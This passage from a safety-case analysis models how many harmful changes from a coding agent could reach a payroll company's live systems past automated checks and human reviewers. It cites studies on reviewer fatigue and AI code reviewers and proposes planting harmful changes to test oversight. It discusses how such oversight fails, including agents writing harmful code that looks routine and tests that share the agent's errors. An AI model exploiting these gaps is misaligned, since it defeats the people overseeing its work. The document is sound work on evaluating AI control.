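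The payroll engineers may do better than the testers, who worked in a test environment where their own systems were not at stake and judged single commands rather than whole changes. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of its plans but only 3 per cent of its permission prompts, which suggests that people look harder at larger decisions. But a rejection doesn't prove that the user found a fault, and the invented figure of 30 per cent is far more favourable than anything Anthropic measured.

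No known published trial has measured uplift to an insider. The trials described earlier gave biology tasks to novices or scientists, whereas a payroll engineer already has the skill, the access and a good idea of how the controls work. The agent might help such an engineer by writing harmful code that looks routine, but it might also hinder them by refusing or leaving a record.

There is also no published count of insiders who try to misuse coding agents. The control meant to stop them is a second person's approval, and there is some evidence about how it works in practice. In the open-source projects covered by *On Autopilot?*, 79.0 per cent of the merged changes that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Many open-source projects have few maintainers, so a company may do better, but it should not assume that a second person has reviewed a change.

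In the table, "direct" means that somebody has measured the same quantity for similar people doing the same job. No sub-claim meets that standard.

| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | Nearest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Approval records matched to every change in the live systems, including those made at night | Survey by Wu and colleagues | Indirect |
| Reliance | Harmful work planted in engineers' sessions, and the share they send on | Experiment recalled in *From Preventive to Reactive* | Indirect |
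| Influence | The same harmful changes shown at random with the agent's description or a neutral one | Mismatches counted by Gong and colleagues | Indirect |
| Reviewers | Harmful changes that have passed the checks, planted in ordinary work | Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers | Indirect |
| Uplift | Staff who try to sabotage a copy of the systems, half of them with the agent | Trials with other people and other harms | None |
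| Misuse by insiders | Records of past sabotage, and malicious requests planted under real staff accounts | Rates of outside review in *On Autopilot?* | None for attempts, indirect for the second approval |

The company could skip the separate trial of influence, which would need about 70 planted changes with each kind of description to measure a difference to within 15 percentage points. If it instead gave every planted change the most persuasive description the agent could write, the reviewers' miss rate would already include the effect of influence.

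### The reviewer claim in numbers

The number of harmful changes that get through follows from four factors:

harmful changes a year = changes a year × share that are harmful × share the checks let through × share of those that engineers approve

At 1,000 changes a day, the engineers send 365,000 changes a year to the checks, and 36.5 of them are harmful. The checks let through 10 per cent of the harmful changes, or 3.65 a year. Engineers approve 30 per cent of those, so about 1.1 harmful changes a year reach the live systems, within the limit of two.

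The 30 per cent figure has to be the engineers' miss rate on harmful changes that the checks have already missed. A rate measured on planted faults of every kind would probably be too low, because the checks tend to catch conspicuous faults that engineers would catch too. If engineers miss 60 per cent of what the checks miss, 2.2 harmful changes a year get through and the top claim fails.

The checks' 10 per cent miss rate is also open to doubt. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude models review 90 changes that other agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but stricter tests and a recheck found that 55 were wrong. Even the best of nine settings accepted 45 per cent of the wrong ones. That figure may overstate the miss rate, because the original requests for 32 of the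 55 may not have required what the stricter tests checked. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose coding tool uses an AI reviewer of this kind.

Their result covers only faults that ordinary tests had missed. If the payroll company's tests caught 78 per cent of harmful changes and an AI reviewer let through 45 per cent of the rest, the two checks together would let through about 10 per cent of all harmful changes. The invented figure is therefore possible only if the tests are good.

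| Case | Changes a day | Checks let through | Engineers approve | Harmful changes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 1,000 | 10% | 30% | 1.1 |
| Engineers tend to miss what the checks miss | 1,000 | 10% | 60% | 2.2 |
| Volume doubles and engineers hurry | 2,000 | 10% | 50% | 3.7 |
| Engineers do as badly as Anthropic's testers | 1,000 | 10% | 95% | 3.5 |
| An AI reviewer is the only check and does as badly as the best one in Shen and colleagues' study | 1,000 | 45% | 30% | 4.9 |

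If the volume doubled and the engineers' miss rate rose to 50 per cent, as many harmful changes would get through as if their review were abolished at the old volume. Even if the miss rate stayed at 30 per cent, doubling the volume would let through 2.2 harmful changes a year. At He and colleagues' company, where each reviewer's load doubled, developers averaged about 44 changes a month by April 2026. At that pace, 200 engineers would produce about 290 a day, and the payroll company already assumes more than three times that volume. At 290 a day, the planned case would allow only one harmful change every three years.

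Insiders hardly affect the total. If there is one insider attempt every ten years and the agent raises its chance of success from 20 to 40 per cent, that adds 0.02 harmful changes a year. But an insider would choose the most damaging change available, so the sub-claim needs its own limit.

### The assumption that matters most

The claim rests on four factors multiplied together, so halving any of them halves the result. The hardest one for the company to check is how often engineers catch faults that the checks missed. The company can count its changes and test the checks on thousands of planted faults at little cost. It can also estimate the share of harmful changes from the harmful ones the checks block, which should number about 33 a year, but engineers would have to pick these out from many false alarms. Shen and colleagues' reviewers rejected about 9 per cent of the correct changes,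 which at this volume would mean nearly 90 false alarms a day.

Ordinary work gives almost no information about the engineers' miss rate, because fewer than four harmful changes a year reach them. The chance of a year with no harmful change in the live systems is about a third at an average of 1.1 a year and a ninth at 2.2, so the company's claim could be false even after such a year.

To measure how often engineers miss harmful changes, the company could tell an agent to write 1,000 of them and run them all through the checks. If the checks let through 10 per cent, the company would mix the remaining 100 or so into the engineers' normal work. If the engineers approved 22 or fewer of 100, the company could claim with 95 per cent confidence that they miss less than 30 per cent of the harmful changes that get past the checks. Engineers whose true miss rate is 20 per cent would pass this test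 about three times in four. At the present volume, the top claim allows a miss rate of up to 55 per cent, so even 45 misses would support it. At twice the volume, it allows at most 27 per cent.

At one planted change a day, the test would take 100 days. During the test, engineers would see harmful changes about 100 times as often as they otherwise would, so the company, like the pharmacy chain, should keep planting them after the test ends and block any planted change that engineers approve.

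If the engineers failed, the company could improve the checks instead. Checks that missed 5 per cent of harmful changes would let through about 1.8 a year even with no human review, which is a strong case for spending money on the checks first. Anthropic's figures also support this, although Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Human review would also still offer some protection if the checks turned out to share a blind spot with the agent.

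### Three defeaters and their answers

The engineers' attention may fade. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' requests, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A limit of ten changes a day helps, but the same engineers may also answer dozens of smaller prompts from their own agents.

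Training alone would not remove this doubt. Wu and colleagues found that 70 per cent of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after they controlled for how much each developer used agents. The company would have to spread its planted changes over the whole day, including the end of long shifts, and report how the miss rate varied with the number of prompts the engineer had already answered. Making engineers feel more accountable for what they approve may also help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation.

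Engineers also may not be able to see what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. A prompt to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but whoever approves it approves everything in the script.

The company could respond by running each change on a copy of the live system and showing the engineer what it altered. The planted changes should then include some that look harmless when read but do damage when run. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who compared the old and new versions of the code line by line were less likely to approve four risky kinds of action without close review. This gives some reason to expect an improvement, but the survey cannot show whether comparing versions made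 developers more careful or whether more careful developers were more likely to compare them.

The last defeater concerns evidence the agent itself produces. If the agent writes both a change to the salary calculation and the test for it, the same misunderstanding can go into both. The engineer then sees the test pass even though the calculation is wrong. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), which follows one person building software with agents, finds extra AI reviewers and monitors useful but warns against treating their output as ground truth.

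RobotCorp's safety case has a suitable approach, which is to keep a register of everything the agent writes that feeds into the evidence and name a separate check for each item. At the payroll company, engineers could write the tests themselves for any change that affects pay. They could also take a comprehension audit on a sample of the changes they approved, though this method is still untested.

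### Events that would force a rewrite

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that a safety case explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid. Beyond its expiry date of 30 June, the payroll module would need a rewrite if any of these things happened:

- The supplier changes the model or the tool's default settings.
- The agent proposes more than 1,000 changes a day for a week, or engineers regularly approve more than ten each.
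- The company lets any kind of change skip human approval.
- Engineers approve more than 22 of the latest 100 planted changes.
- The checks block 16 or more harmful changes in a quarter, about twice the expected number.
- Three harmful changes reach the live systems within a year.

A change to default settings is easy to overlook. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans so that an automated check, rather than the user, approved the agent's actions. Administrators could choose a different setting for their organisation, but a company on one of those plans that had not done so could have lost human approval of those actions without deciding to give it up.

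The threshold of three harmful changes is a compromise between false alarms and missed increases in the rate. If the module's figures are right, three or more would get through in about one year in ten, and the company would rewrite a sound module. If the true rate had risen to 3.7 a year, three or more would get through in about seven years in ten. For each harmful change, the company should record which people and checks examined it and how long it took to discover. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues for reviews of this kind. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such reviews detect problems only after they occur.

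While the company repeats the test of its engineers, it should assume they catch no harmful changes. If the other three factors still hold, the agent could then propose at most about 550 changes a day without exceeding the limit of two harmful changes a year.
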